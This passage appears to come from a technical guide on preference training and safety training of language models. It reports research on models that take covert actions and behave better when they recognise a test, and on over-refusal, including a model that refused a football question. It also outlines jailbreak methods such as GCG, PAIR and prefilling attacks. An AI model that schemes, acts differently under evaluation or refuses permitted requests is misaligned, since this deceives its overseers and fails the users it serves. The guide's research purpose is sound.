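ORPO combines SFT and preference training into one stage. But this leaves the developer with no SFT model to sample preference pairs from, so, as Li and colleagues note, a stronger teacher model typically writes them. The developer also cannot check an SFT model for weaknesses and then choose preference data to address them.

Li and colleagues started ORPO from an SFT model to compare it fairly with DPO, so they did not test it as a single stage. But they found that ORPO depended less on the amount of SFT, and Saeidi and colleagues found that CPO, which also includes an imitation term, performed only slightly worse without SFT. Both results are encouraging for single-stage training, but neither shows that it matches a well-tuned sequence of SFT and preference training.

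Developers can also repeat a stage. In repeated DPO, they train on one set of pairs, have the new policy write fresh answers, label those, and train again. They often make the latest policy the new reference model, which weakens the overall restraint on the policy. If each round reaches its ideal policy and the rewards stay the same, the result after *n* rounds is

π_n(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(n × r(x, y) / β)

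Here π_ref is the original reference model. Three rounds with β = 1 therefore produce the same policy as one round with β = 1/3. In the earlier two-answer example, where one round raised the refusal rate from 20% to 40%, a second round raises it to 65% and a third to 83%. The effects of the scorer's mistakes accumulate in the same way, because each round's KL penalty limits only the distance from the previous round's policy.

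In practice, the main reason to add a round is to train on new answers, as in Swamy and colleagues' extra round after offline DPO. The Apertus team ran offline DPO on answers from 24 other models before running online DPO on its 70B model, because online DPO alone made the model's answers short and brittle. The offline round may have helped by supplying kinds of answers that the model seldom wrote, which the online round could then refine.

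DeepSeek-R1's developers repeated both SFT and reinforcement learning. The second round of SFT used about 200,000 general examples and about 600,000 solutions that the model had written after its first reinforcement learning stage. This round turned what the model had discovered by trial and error into demonstrations, and added tasks that the verifiers did not cover.

### Safety training in both stages

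Deliberative alignment is an OpenAI method that teaches a reasoning model to consult written safety rules before it answers (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, *Deliberative Alignment*, 2024). It illustrates how safety training can be divided between SFT and reinforcement learning.

The researchers first gave a model a prompt and the relevant rules, and collected its reasoning and answer. For the bank request, the model might reason that the message impersonates a bank to steal PINs and that the rules on fraud require a refusal. A judge model with access to the rules discarded poor examples. The researchers then removed the rules from the prompts and ran SFT on the remaining examples, so that the model learned to recall and apply the rules by itself. In the reinforcement learning stage, a judge with access to the rules scored the model's new answers. The judge did not see the reasoning, because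 rewarding it directly might teach the model to write reasoning that looks safe but hides the real basis for its answer.

Guan and colleagues compared models that had safety data in SFT only, in reinforcement learning only, in both, or in neither. All four models went through both stages, with the ordinary training for other abilities. The models with safety data in only one stage had results between those of the models with it in both and in neither. The researchers suggest that SFT teaches the model to reason about the rules, and that reinforcement learning teaches it to use this reasoning more effectively. The results support using both stages for safety, but the researchers did not test the opposite order.

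In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, applied the method to a different problem. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained two OpenAI reasoning models to follow rules against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. They then measured how often the models took such actions in 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks:

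| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The rate fell by a factor of about 30 in both models, though some serious failures remained. This comparison covers the whole procedure, so it does not separate the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning.

Schoen and colleagues also could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models behaving better because they recognised a test. The models' reasoning sometimes mentioned that a task might be an evaluation, and covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The rate of covert actions in ordinary use could therefore be higher than 0.4%.

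## Which methods best teach a model to refuse harmful requests?

Deliberative alignment worked best with safety data in both SFT and reinforcement learning, but its developers did not compare training methods on that data. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 make such comparisons, and in each, SFT did worse than the best alternative. Their results differ on ORPO, which looks weak in one study and strong in another, and on whether online training helps.

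### Six methods on LLaMA-7B

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO by applying each to the same model. This was LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model that Meta released in 2023, after SFT on ordinary instructions from AlpacaFarm. All four methods used the same mixture of about 9,700 AlpacaFarm examples and 10,800 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each PKU-SafeRLHF example paired a safe answer with an unsafe one.

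PPO needed a reward model, which the team trained on the same mixture and also used for best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model.

The team tested each model on harmful questions from three datasets. Held-out questions from PKU-SafeRLHF resembled the training data, while those from BeaverTails and DataAdvisor were unfamiliar. Llama 3.1 70B judged the answers, and in a check it agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of safety judgements. The table gives the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer. These results are for a temperature of 0.1, at which a model nearly always chooses its most likely next token.

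| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |

Models trained with each method looked fairly safe on questions like those in the training data. On unfamiliar questions, models trained with ORPO and KTO gave harmful answers about a third to a half of the time, while those trained with DPO and PPO did so less than 20% of the time. Testing only on familiar questions would have missed most of this difference.

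PPO's lead over DPO on DataAdvisor is unreliable. PPO gave harmful answers to 4 of the 1,000 questions (0.4%) and DPO to 26 (2.6%), but at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the model's answers vary more, the rates were 2.0% for PPO and 2.4% for DPO. DPO did better than PPO on the other two datasets at both temperatures.

The 91% for SFT is weak evidence of how well SFT teaches refusals, because the SFT model was trained without safety data. A fair test of SFT would have trained the model on the safe answers from the same pairs.

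Best-of-16 failed for a related reason. At a temperature of 0.1, the 16 answers were nearly alike, so the reward model had little to choose from. At 1.0, the harmful rate fell only to 73.9%. The SFT model gave a safe answer about 8.7% of the time at that temperature. If that chance were the same for every question, 16 answers would include a safe one 77% of the time, and a perfect reward model would cut the harmful rate to about 23%. Either the safe answers were concentrated in a few questions or the reward model often failed to pick them. PPO did far better with the same reward model because it could change what the policy wrote.

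### False refusals and unhelpful refusals

None of these methods made models refuse many ordinary requests. At a temperature of 0.1, the rate of false refusals was at most 2.2% on the three sets of general instructions. But these prompts were neutral, so the test would not show whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Linux process.

The team also set PPO's KL penalty to keep the divergence from the reference model below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that level. This choice partly explains PPO's low rate of false refusals. It also suggests that stronger optimisation against the same reward model would have made the model safer but caused more false refusals.

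A refusal is more useful when it also explains the danger or suggests a safe alternative. Janiak and colleagues measured how well models did this when they declined harmful requests. On DataAdvisor, DPO's refusals matched or beat the reference answer on this measure 56% of the time, compared with 22% for PPO and 11% for ORPO. For the bank request, DPO would be more likely to add advice on spotting fraudulent messages. DPO's answers were also longer in general, and the judge rated them less concise than the SFT model's on ordinary instructions.

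LLaMA-7B is an old model, pretrained on less than a tenth as much text as Llama 3.1. The harmful questions in the tests also lacked the elaborate disguises that attackers use, so low rates here do not show that the model resists jailbreaks.

### ORPO and SFT with reasoning on newer models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested disguised requests on three newer pretrained models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B). They trained each model in three ways. Ordinary SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails. SFT with reasoning used the same prompts, but each demonstration began with an explanation, written by GPT-4o, of why the request was safe or harmful. ORPO used 11,179 prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer, apparently all from BeaverTails.

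They measured attack success on 2,000 harmful requests in adversarial wording from WildJailbreak and 420 requests from StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT set had 60 direct requests and 60 for each of six disguises, such as role-play or text with the vowels removed. A safety classifier, LlamaGuard-3-8B, labeled each answer as harmful or not. They measured over-refusal as the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused. These prompts resemble harmful ones, much as "How can I tell whether a text message really comes from my bank?" resembles the bank request.

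| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
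| Gemma | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison, although for Qwen on StrongREJECT its lead over reasoning was too small to matter. It also refused about a third of the harmless prompts. Ordinary SFT let more attacks through and refused more of the harmless prompts, between 36% and 62%.

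Reasoning lowered over-refusal below the level of ordinary SFT in all three models, and Gemma refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts. But it did little against WildJailbreak attacks, which still succeeded between 37% and 45% of the time. In one example, Llama's reasoning classified a request for coded misinformation about a public figure as safe creative writing, and the model complied. Reasoning also makes every answer longer and more expensive.

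The choice between ORPO and reasoning therefore depends on the requests a system receives. Suppose Gemma gets 1,000 suspicious-looking requests, made up of 10 WildJailbreak attacks and 990 harmless prompts like those in XSTest. At the rates in the table, the ORPO model would answer fewer than one attack and refuse 313 harmless requests, while the model with reasoning would answer about four attacks and refuse eight harmless requests. The 313 refusals might be justified if one successful attack could do grave damage, but they would be a serious defect in an ordinary assistant.

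An average over different attacks can also hide a weakness to some of them. Qwen trained with ORPO answered 16 of the 420 StrongREJECT requests, and 11 of those 16 were among the 60 requests with the vowels removed. Llama after ordinary SFT was weakest against different disguises, answering 65% of the role-play requests and 57% of those that told it to begin with a cheerful agreement, compared with roughly 20–30% for the other disguises.

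Nguyen and colleagues measured over-refusal by searching each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I must decline". Earlier research found that this method agrees closely with human judgement on XSTest. But pretrained models seldom use these phrases before post-training, so their low over-refusal figures may be misleading.

### What changes inside the model

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the parts of each network that produce a refusal. They compared the network's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, and took the average difference as a "refusal direction". In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after SFT with reasoning. They then replaced the activity of single components to see which ones changed the answer. In Llama, one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens,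 had the largest effect after SFT and suppressed refusals, while ORPO spread the effects over other components. Steering, which adds or subtracts the refusal direction, could sometimes correct behaviour without more training. In Gemma, steering cut ORPO's over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while WildJailbreak attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0% on a smaller sample. In Llama, strong steering towards refusal destroyed the model's ability to answer knowledge questions. The classification of borderline prompts was somewhat unstable, as two runs of the same Gemma ORPO model differed on 18 of 256 harmless prompts despite settings meant to give identical results.

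### TARS: reinforcement learning with reasoning

Neither study combined reasoning with online training. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, with a method called TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety). They used Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions.

The model first went through a short round of SFT on about 3,600 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers to harmful prompts. It then trained with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, writing eight answers to each. Some of these prompts were harmful and the rest were harmless, including some that only sounded dangerous. An automated moderation service scored the final answers to harmful prompts for harm. A reward model scored answers to harmless prompts on how well they did the task, so needless refusals received low scores.

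Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three alternatives that used the same prompts and about the same amount of compute:

| Training | Reasons before answering? | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Yes | Eight DeepSeek-R1 demonstrations per prompt |
| DPO with an added SFT term | Yes | Four pairs per prompt, ranked by the TARS reward |
| Reinforcement learning | No | The TARS reward on the model's own answers |
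| TARS | Yes | The TARS reward on the model's own answers |

For each method, they trained five models on data with between 10% and 90% harmful prompts. They measured resistance to four kinds of attack on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful tasks, and compliance with harmless prompts from XSTest. Plotting compliance against resistance shows how much helpfulness each method loses at a given level of safety.

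TARS had the best trade-off between safety and refusal, and reinforcement learning without reasoning also did better than SFT with reasoning. A larger share of harmful prompts made models trained with these two online methods safer but more likely to refuse, and made little difference to the safety of the SFT and DPO models. A developer using reinforcement learning could therefore adjust the balance by changing the mixture of prompts.

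The clearest safety figures compare TARS and SFT when half the prompts were harmful. GCG is an attack that uses access to the model's weights to find a string of characters that makes it comply. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request until it works. The table converts the reported defence rates to attack success:

| Attack and form of the answer | SFT with reasoning | TARS |
|---|---|---|
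| PAIR, with complete reasoning | 27.0% | 5.6% |
| GCG, with complete reasoning | 17.3% | 7.2% |
| GCG, with broken reasoning | 21.1% | 16.2% |

The GCG attack broke the reasoning format in 31% of TARS's answers and 8% of the SFT model's. Weighted by these shares, the attack's overall success rate was about 10% against TARS and 18% against the SFT model.

The type of attack also changed the ranking of the weaker methods. SFT with reasoning resisted GCG better than reinforcement learning without reasoning, but the order reversed under PAIR. One reason may be that GCG had a different target in each case. Optimising a string against a reasoning model's final answer would have taken too much computation, so Kim and colleagues optimised it to replace the start of the reasoning. The model sometimes wrote a harmful answer in its reasoning and then a safe final answer, and the test counted only the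 final answer.

### How reinforcement learning can teach a model to refuse everything

A model can answer a harmful prompt safely in many ways, but a short refusal is the easiest to find. When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum and the answers became much shorter. The resulting model refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football, raising concerns about injuries and the ambiguity of "shoot". If the SFT data contained examples with empty reasoning, the model could learn to skip reasoning and refuse immediately.

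Adding harmless prompts with their own reward largely prevented this, since the model then earned a high reward on the football question only by answering it. Adding ambiguous prompts reduced refusals further without making the model less safe. Ambiguous prompts matter because a model can tell fraud from football by looking for alarming words, but those words aren't enough to tell the bank request, which it should refuse, from a question about how to recognise a fake bank message, which it should answer.

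The first round of SFT also had to be light. Using a higher learning rate and twice as many passes through the data made the model's answers less varied and the trade-off after reinforcement learning worse. This matches what Li, Yu and Wang found with GRPO on security flaws.

The comparison with SFT and DPO may understate how well DPO works. Both methods used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 300 times the rate Janiak and colleagues used for DPO and could have damaged the DPO model. Kim and colleagues tried other settings for SFT, including a lower learning rate and training on the best eight of 16 DeepSeek-R1 answers, and none closed the gap. They describe no similar check for DPO. The study also covers only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

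### Why ORPO looks weak in one study and strong in another

ORPO beat SFT in both studies that tested it. Janiak and colleagues found that it cut harmful answers from 91% to 50% on DataAdvisor and from 58% to 39% on BeaverTails, but DPO and PPO did much better. Nguyen and colleagues compared ORPO only with two forms of SFT, not with DPO, KTO or PPO.

The two studies also applied ORPO to different kinds of models. The first used a model that had already learned to follow instructions through SFT on data with no refusals. The second used pretrained models, as ORPO's designers intended, and these learned to answer and to refuse at the same time.

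The training mixture may matter as much. About half of the examples in the first study were ordinary instructions, whereas the second study apparently trained ORPO only on safety data. Training only on safety data would favour refusals, which could explain both the low attack success and part of the over-refusal. Newer models with far more pretraining may also recognise harm in unfamiliar wording more easily.

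Janiak and colleagues gave ORPO's comparison term, which trains the model to separate good answers from bad ones, a weight of 0.5, while Nguyen and colleagues gave it 0.1. Janiak and colleagues got the weaker result despite the higher weight, so too little weight on this term does not explain the difference.

Nobody has changed these factors one at a time. The two studies are consistent with ORPO being better than SFT and worse than well-tuned DPO, but the evidence for the DPO comparison comes from one old model.

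### Effects of the loss

Janiak and colleagues trained models with DPO, KTO and ORPO on the same safe and unsafe answers. On DataAdvisor, the models' harmful response rates were 2.6%, 37.1% and 50.1%, respectively. Because the training answers were the same, the remaining explanations for these gaps are the losses and their settings.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that the SFT term in ORPO's loss made it generalise poorly. This is plausible, since imitating one refusal does not show the model what made the request harmful. But KTO, which has no SFT term, also did poorly on unfamiliar questions.

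Another possible explanation is KTO's higher β, which the team set to 0.5, compared with 0.1 for DPO. This held KTO closer to a reference model that answered 91% of the DataAdvisor questions harmfully. For example, once a good refusal's log-ratio has risen to 5 above KTO's reference point, the push to raise it further is at 28% of its maximum with β at 0.5, but would be at 94% with β at 0.1. KTO might have performed closer to DPO with the same β, so the experiment does not show that KTO's loss is inherently worse for safety.

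DPO's good result also depended on its training pairs, about half of which contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one. In Tülu 3, where most pairs ranked answers by general quality, safety scores fell after DPO.

### Effects of bad examples

A developer could measure the value of rejected answers by comparing SFT on the preferred answers alone with a pairwise method on the full pairs. None of the three studies did this. Janiak and colleagues trained their SFT model on neither the safe nor the unsafe answers, and Nguyen and colleagues gave ORPO different prompts as well as rejected answers. Kim and colleagues trained their DPO model on rejected answers and it gained little over SFT, but its learning rate makes that result hard to interpret.

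There is one hint that training on both safe and unsafe answers helps. In all three models Nguyen and colleagues tested, the version trained with ORPO refused fewer harmless prompts than the version trained with ordinary SFT, even though the SFT data included 16,000 harmless requests and the ORPO data apparently included none. Seeing a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question may have taught the models what makes an answer harmful, not just which topics call for a refusal. The result could also come from differences in the number and choice of prompts used for each method.

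### Effects of online sampling

Janiak and colleagues found no clear benefit from online training, since DPO matched or beat PPO on most of the harmful questions. Both methods learned from the same human preferences, although PPO did so through a reward model. In the TARS experiments, both online methods had a better trade-off than SFT and DPO. Online sampling may explain that advantage, but the SFT model learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers instead of its own, and the learning rates were very different.

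The effect of reasoning is better isolated, because TARS and reinforcement learning without reasoning used the same prompts, rewards and settings. TARS had the better trade-off. Reasoning also reduced over-refusal in all three models that Nguyen and colleagues trained with SFT, so its benefit did not depend on online training.

The literature lacks a version of Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison of offline and online DPO that uses harmful and ambiguous prompts. Such an experiment would show whether training on answers the model generates during training helps it learn when to refuse.

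## Why can training on preference pairs weaken refusals?

DPO made LLaMA-7B much safer in Janiak and colleagues' tests, but it can also make a model refuse less. The DPO loss falls when the probability of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected one, even if both probabilities fall. The lost probability then goes to other answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, such as another refusal, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as the fake bank message.

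The gap can also widen while both answers become more likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) warns that an unsafe rejected answer can gain probability in this way.

### From "No" to "Yes"

Razin and colleagues first studied displacement with one-word answers. They asked small models whether the models would say a given statement, and ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" at one point fell from 0.85 to 0.01. After five updates, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. By the 25th update, most of the probability had moved to lowercase "no", so the harmful shift toward "Yes" was temporary in this case.

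"Yes" gains because of how the model scores words and how DPO changes those scores. The model stores a list of numbers for every word and computes another list for the text so far. To get a word's score, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. DPO moves the text's list in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". These two words have similar lists, so the subtraction cancels much of what they share, including their negative meaning.

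In the invented example below, the first number measures agreement and the second measures how ordinary the word is. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1), which points towards agreement because "Never" is the stronger denial. The table shows the effect of adding (1, 1) to the text's list:

| Word | Its numbers | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−2, 1) | −1 | 60% | 10% |
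| Never (rejected) | (−3, 0) | −3 | 30% | 1% |
| Yes (not in the pair) | (2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 90% |

"No" went from twice as likely as "Never" to about 15 times as likely, so the DPO loss fell, but the model now nearly always answers "Yes".

### Pairs of two refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. They took about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and had each model write two answers to each. A judge model marked refusals as preferred. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them.

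Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. One pass of DPO over the pairs cut Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. For example, Llama wrote an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, which it had twice declined to do before training.

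The researchers used the highest learning rate that kept training stable, which may have made the drop larger. Switching to IPO did not prevent the drop.

To find the pairs responsible, they developed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H(y) is the sum of the network's internal lists of numbers over the tokens of answer *y*, the score is

CHES = H(y_w) · H(y_l) − ‖H(y_w)‖²

A high score means the network represents the two answers similarly. On subsets of 512 pairs from ordinary preference datasets, higher scores were associated with larger drops in the preferred answers' probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these drops.

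For the refusal data, the team adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, or about 18 pairs. They also tried adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, and using pairs of answers from other models, where people had labelled one answer as a refusal and the other as not a refusal.

| Training | Change in preferred answer's log-probability, Gemma | Change in preferred answer's log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
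|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering also greatly reduced the amount of training, which would limit the damage but would not by itself raise the refusal rate. Training on the filtered data still made the preferred refusals less likely, so the probability they lost probably moved to other refusals.

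### Displacement without lost refusals

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found that displacement can occur even when DPO improves safety. They trained pretrained models from eight families with SFT on ordinary instructions, then with DPO on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. DPO substantially lowered attack success, but the preferred answers became less likely in the Gemma 2 run that they tracked. After DPO, the models also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers in general.

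The models' starting points may explain why the two studies disagree. Razin and colleagues' models already refused most requests and trained mainly on pairs of similar refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa's models had no dedicated safety training, so they could learn more from pairs that contrast safe and unsafe answers.

Their method, Suan, adds a penalty when either answer's probability moves away from the reference model's. In their tests, models trained with Suan were nearly as safe as those trained with DPO and made fewer needless refusals. They tuned Suan's settings but used published defaults for DPO, so the comparison favours Suan. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes two other remedies: longer SFT before DPO, and DPO-Positive, a loss that keeps the preferred answer from becoming less likely.

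### Who wrote the answers

The source of the answers in each pair can also affect safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pairs from different sources on six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model first went through SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then DPO on answers to the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts.

The team tested the models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rate in percent:

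| Preferred answer / rejected answer | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's / the model's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| A larger model's / the model's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| The dataset's preferred answer / the model's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |
| Both from the dataset, labelled by people | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
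| Best / worst from six similar models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Best / worst from all 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Best / worst of the model's own | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |

In the last three rows, a reward model chose the best and worst answers. Training on pairs written entirely by the model being trained gave the lowest attack success in all six cases. Pairing a stronger model's answer with the model's own gave some of the worst results. The pattern was the same when the experiment was repeated with prompts from another safety dataset, HH-RLHF.

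The source of the pairs made little difference to general ability. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on UltraFeedback prompts and averaged each model's scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning. For each starting model, these averages differed by no more than 2 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, models trained on GPT-4o's answers scored 4 to 11 points higher than models trained only on their own answers.

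Wang and colleagues argue that mixed pairs, whose answers come from different models, let the model being trained learn superficial differences between those sources. If every preferred answer comes from GPT-4o, the model can reduce its loss by imitating GPT-4o's style without learning which requests to refuse. When the pairs included GPT-4o's answers, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate preferred from rejected answers nearly perfectly. When the model generated both answers itself, the loss fell slowly and the classifier made more mistakes.

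They could not identify which differences mattered. Training on pairs that combined the dataset's preferred answers with the model's own gave an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% when they matched the average lengths, 60% when they instead removed odd formatting, and 53% when they instead kept only pairs in which both answers were equally relevant.

The labelling rule may be a simpler explanation. In the first three rows, the model's own answer is always the rejected one, even when it is a good refusal, so training makes the model less likely to give its own refusals. The third and fourth rows support this explanation. They use the same preferred answers, but replacing the dataset's rejected answers with the model's own raised attack success by at least 27 points in every model.

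The last three rows avoid this problem because a reward model labels all the answers. The advantage of self-written pairs is smaller in these rows, and for some models it is within the margin of error for 100 requests. The advantage also depends on how the researchers count refusals. When they searched answers for standard refusal phrases instead of using GPT-4o, pairs from all 11 models always did at least as well as self-written pairs. But a phrase search misses refusals with unusual wording, so GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable.

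Wang and colleagues report no attack success rates for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the bad pairs weakened existing refusals or just failed to strengthen them.

Razin and colleagues recommend pairs with distinct answers, while Wang and colleagues warn against pairs that are too easy to tell apart. Both could be right if each pair should contain a refusal and a compliant answer from the same source. For the bank request, a developer could sample the model until it writes both a refusal and a fake message, then pair them.

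### Why DPO stops reinforcing refusals

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, identify another weakness in how DPO teaches refusals. DPO scales each update by a weight that shrinks as the gap between the two answers' log-ratios widens. If β is 0.5 and the fake bank message's log-ratio has fallen to −10 while the refusal's is still 0, the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007. DPO has almost stopped reinforcing the refusal, even though it is no more likely than when training began.

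Their replacement, DOOR (Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal), trains on the two answers separately:

L_DOOR = −log π(refusal | request + start of harmful answer) − (2/β) log σ(−β ρ(harmful answer))

The left-hand term is SFT on the refusal, with the opening words of a harmful answer placed before it. For the bank request, the model might be given "Dear customer, your account" and trained to continue with "I can't help with this." This teaches it to stop after it has begun a harmful answer. The right-hand term makes the harmful answer less likely than it was under the reference model. A version called W-DOOR gives more weight to the words that matter most in a refusal, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing the reference model's probabilities with those of a model trained for safety, such as one trained with DPO.

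The results below are percentages for Llama-3-8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. AutoDAN searches for readable text that makes the model comply. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker approaches the harmful request gradually over a conversation.

| Test | Before training | SFT | DPO | DOOR | W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling attack success | 54.7 | 7.1 | 21.0 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
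| GCG attack success | 30.7 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| AutoDAN attack success | 19.8 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| Multi-turn attack success | 52.1 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 48.9 | 44.7 |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 40.9 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 40.7 | 44.0 |

DPO made this model safer against three of the four attacks. But after a harmful opening, the trained model gave the words of the safe answers a lower probability than the original model did, which is another case of displacement. SFT with harmful openings matched DPO against GCG and AutoDAN and did much better against prefilling, so most of DOOR's advantage against that attack may come from those openings. None of the methods did much against multi-turn attacks on this model, though W-DOOR cut their success rate on Gemma-2-2B from 55.4% to 34.7%.

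### The Manacá-1B experiments

DPO can also fail even when the preferred refusals become more likely. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. The first two, on an earlier version of the model, used pairs from an existing dataset and then pairs based on the model's own answers. The third used about 28,400 pairs from other developers.

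In the attempt with the model's own answers, the model ranked almost every pair correctly during training, and the average margin reached 1.03. But when the team tested it on 16 harmful requests that it had not trained on, it refused none of them.

The training log contains a possible explanation. The preferred refusals had an average scaled log-ratio of 0.85 with β at 0.1, so a typical refusal had become about 4,900 times as likely. But a refusal that started with a probability of one in a billion would still have a probability of only about one in 200,000, so a large margin does not mean that the model will write the refusal.

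The team turned to SFT, using 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to harmless requests and 1,700 general examples. The new model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests, up from about 1–3% before safety training. It also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests. A model trained on an earlier mixture with only 200 general examples refused half of the harmless requests in a smaller test.

This evidence comes from one small model, and the SFT and DPO runs used different data. The team reports only two DPO settings for the model's own answers, so better tuning might have worked.

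### Checking the answers a model writes

A developer who watches only the DPO loss or margin could miss all of these failures. Tracking the preferred answer's probability helps to detect displacement, but it does not reliably predict safety either:

| DPO run | Preferred answers became | Resistance to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all pairs | Less likely | Fell |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, filtered pairs | Less likely | Rose |
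| Gemma 2, PKU-SafeRLHF pairs | Less likely | Rose |
| Manacá-1B, the model's own answers | More likely | Did not change |

The more reliable check is to compare how often the model refuses harmful requests that were not in its training data, before and after DPO. The test should also include harmless requests that sound similar, to measure over-refusal. It needs enough requests, because a model that refuses none of 16 could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 17%. The Manacá team expanded its final test to 218 requests for this reason. Someone should also read a sample of the answers. When the team did this, four of the six answers that its automatic check had not counted as refusals turned out to be refusals in unexpected wording.

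## What happens when the model learns to exploit the feedback?

In over-optimisation, the measured reward keeps rising during training, but the true quality of the answers peaks and then falls. This can happen because the reward only approximates what the developer wants. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to refusals that explain why a request is dangerous. At first, training adds useful warnings about fraud to the refusal of the bank request. Later, the score keeps rising as training adds many more paragraphs of warnings that readers don't want.

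### Measuring the peak

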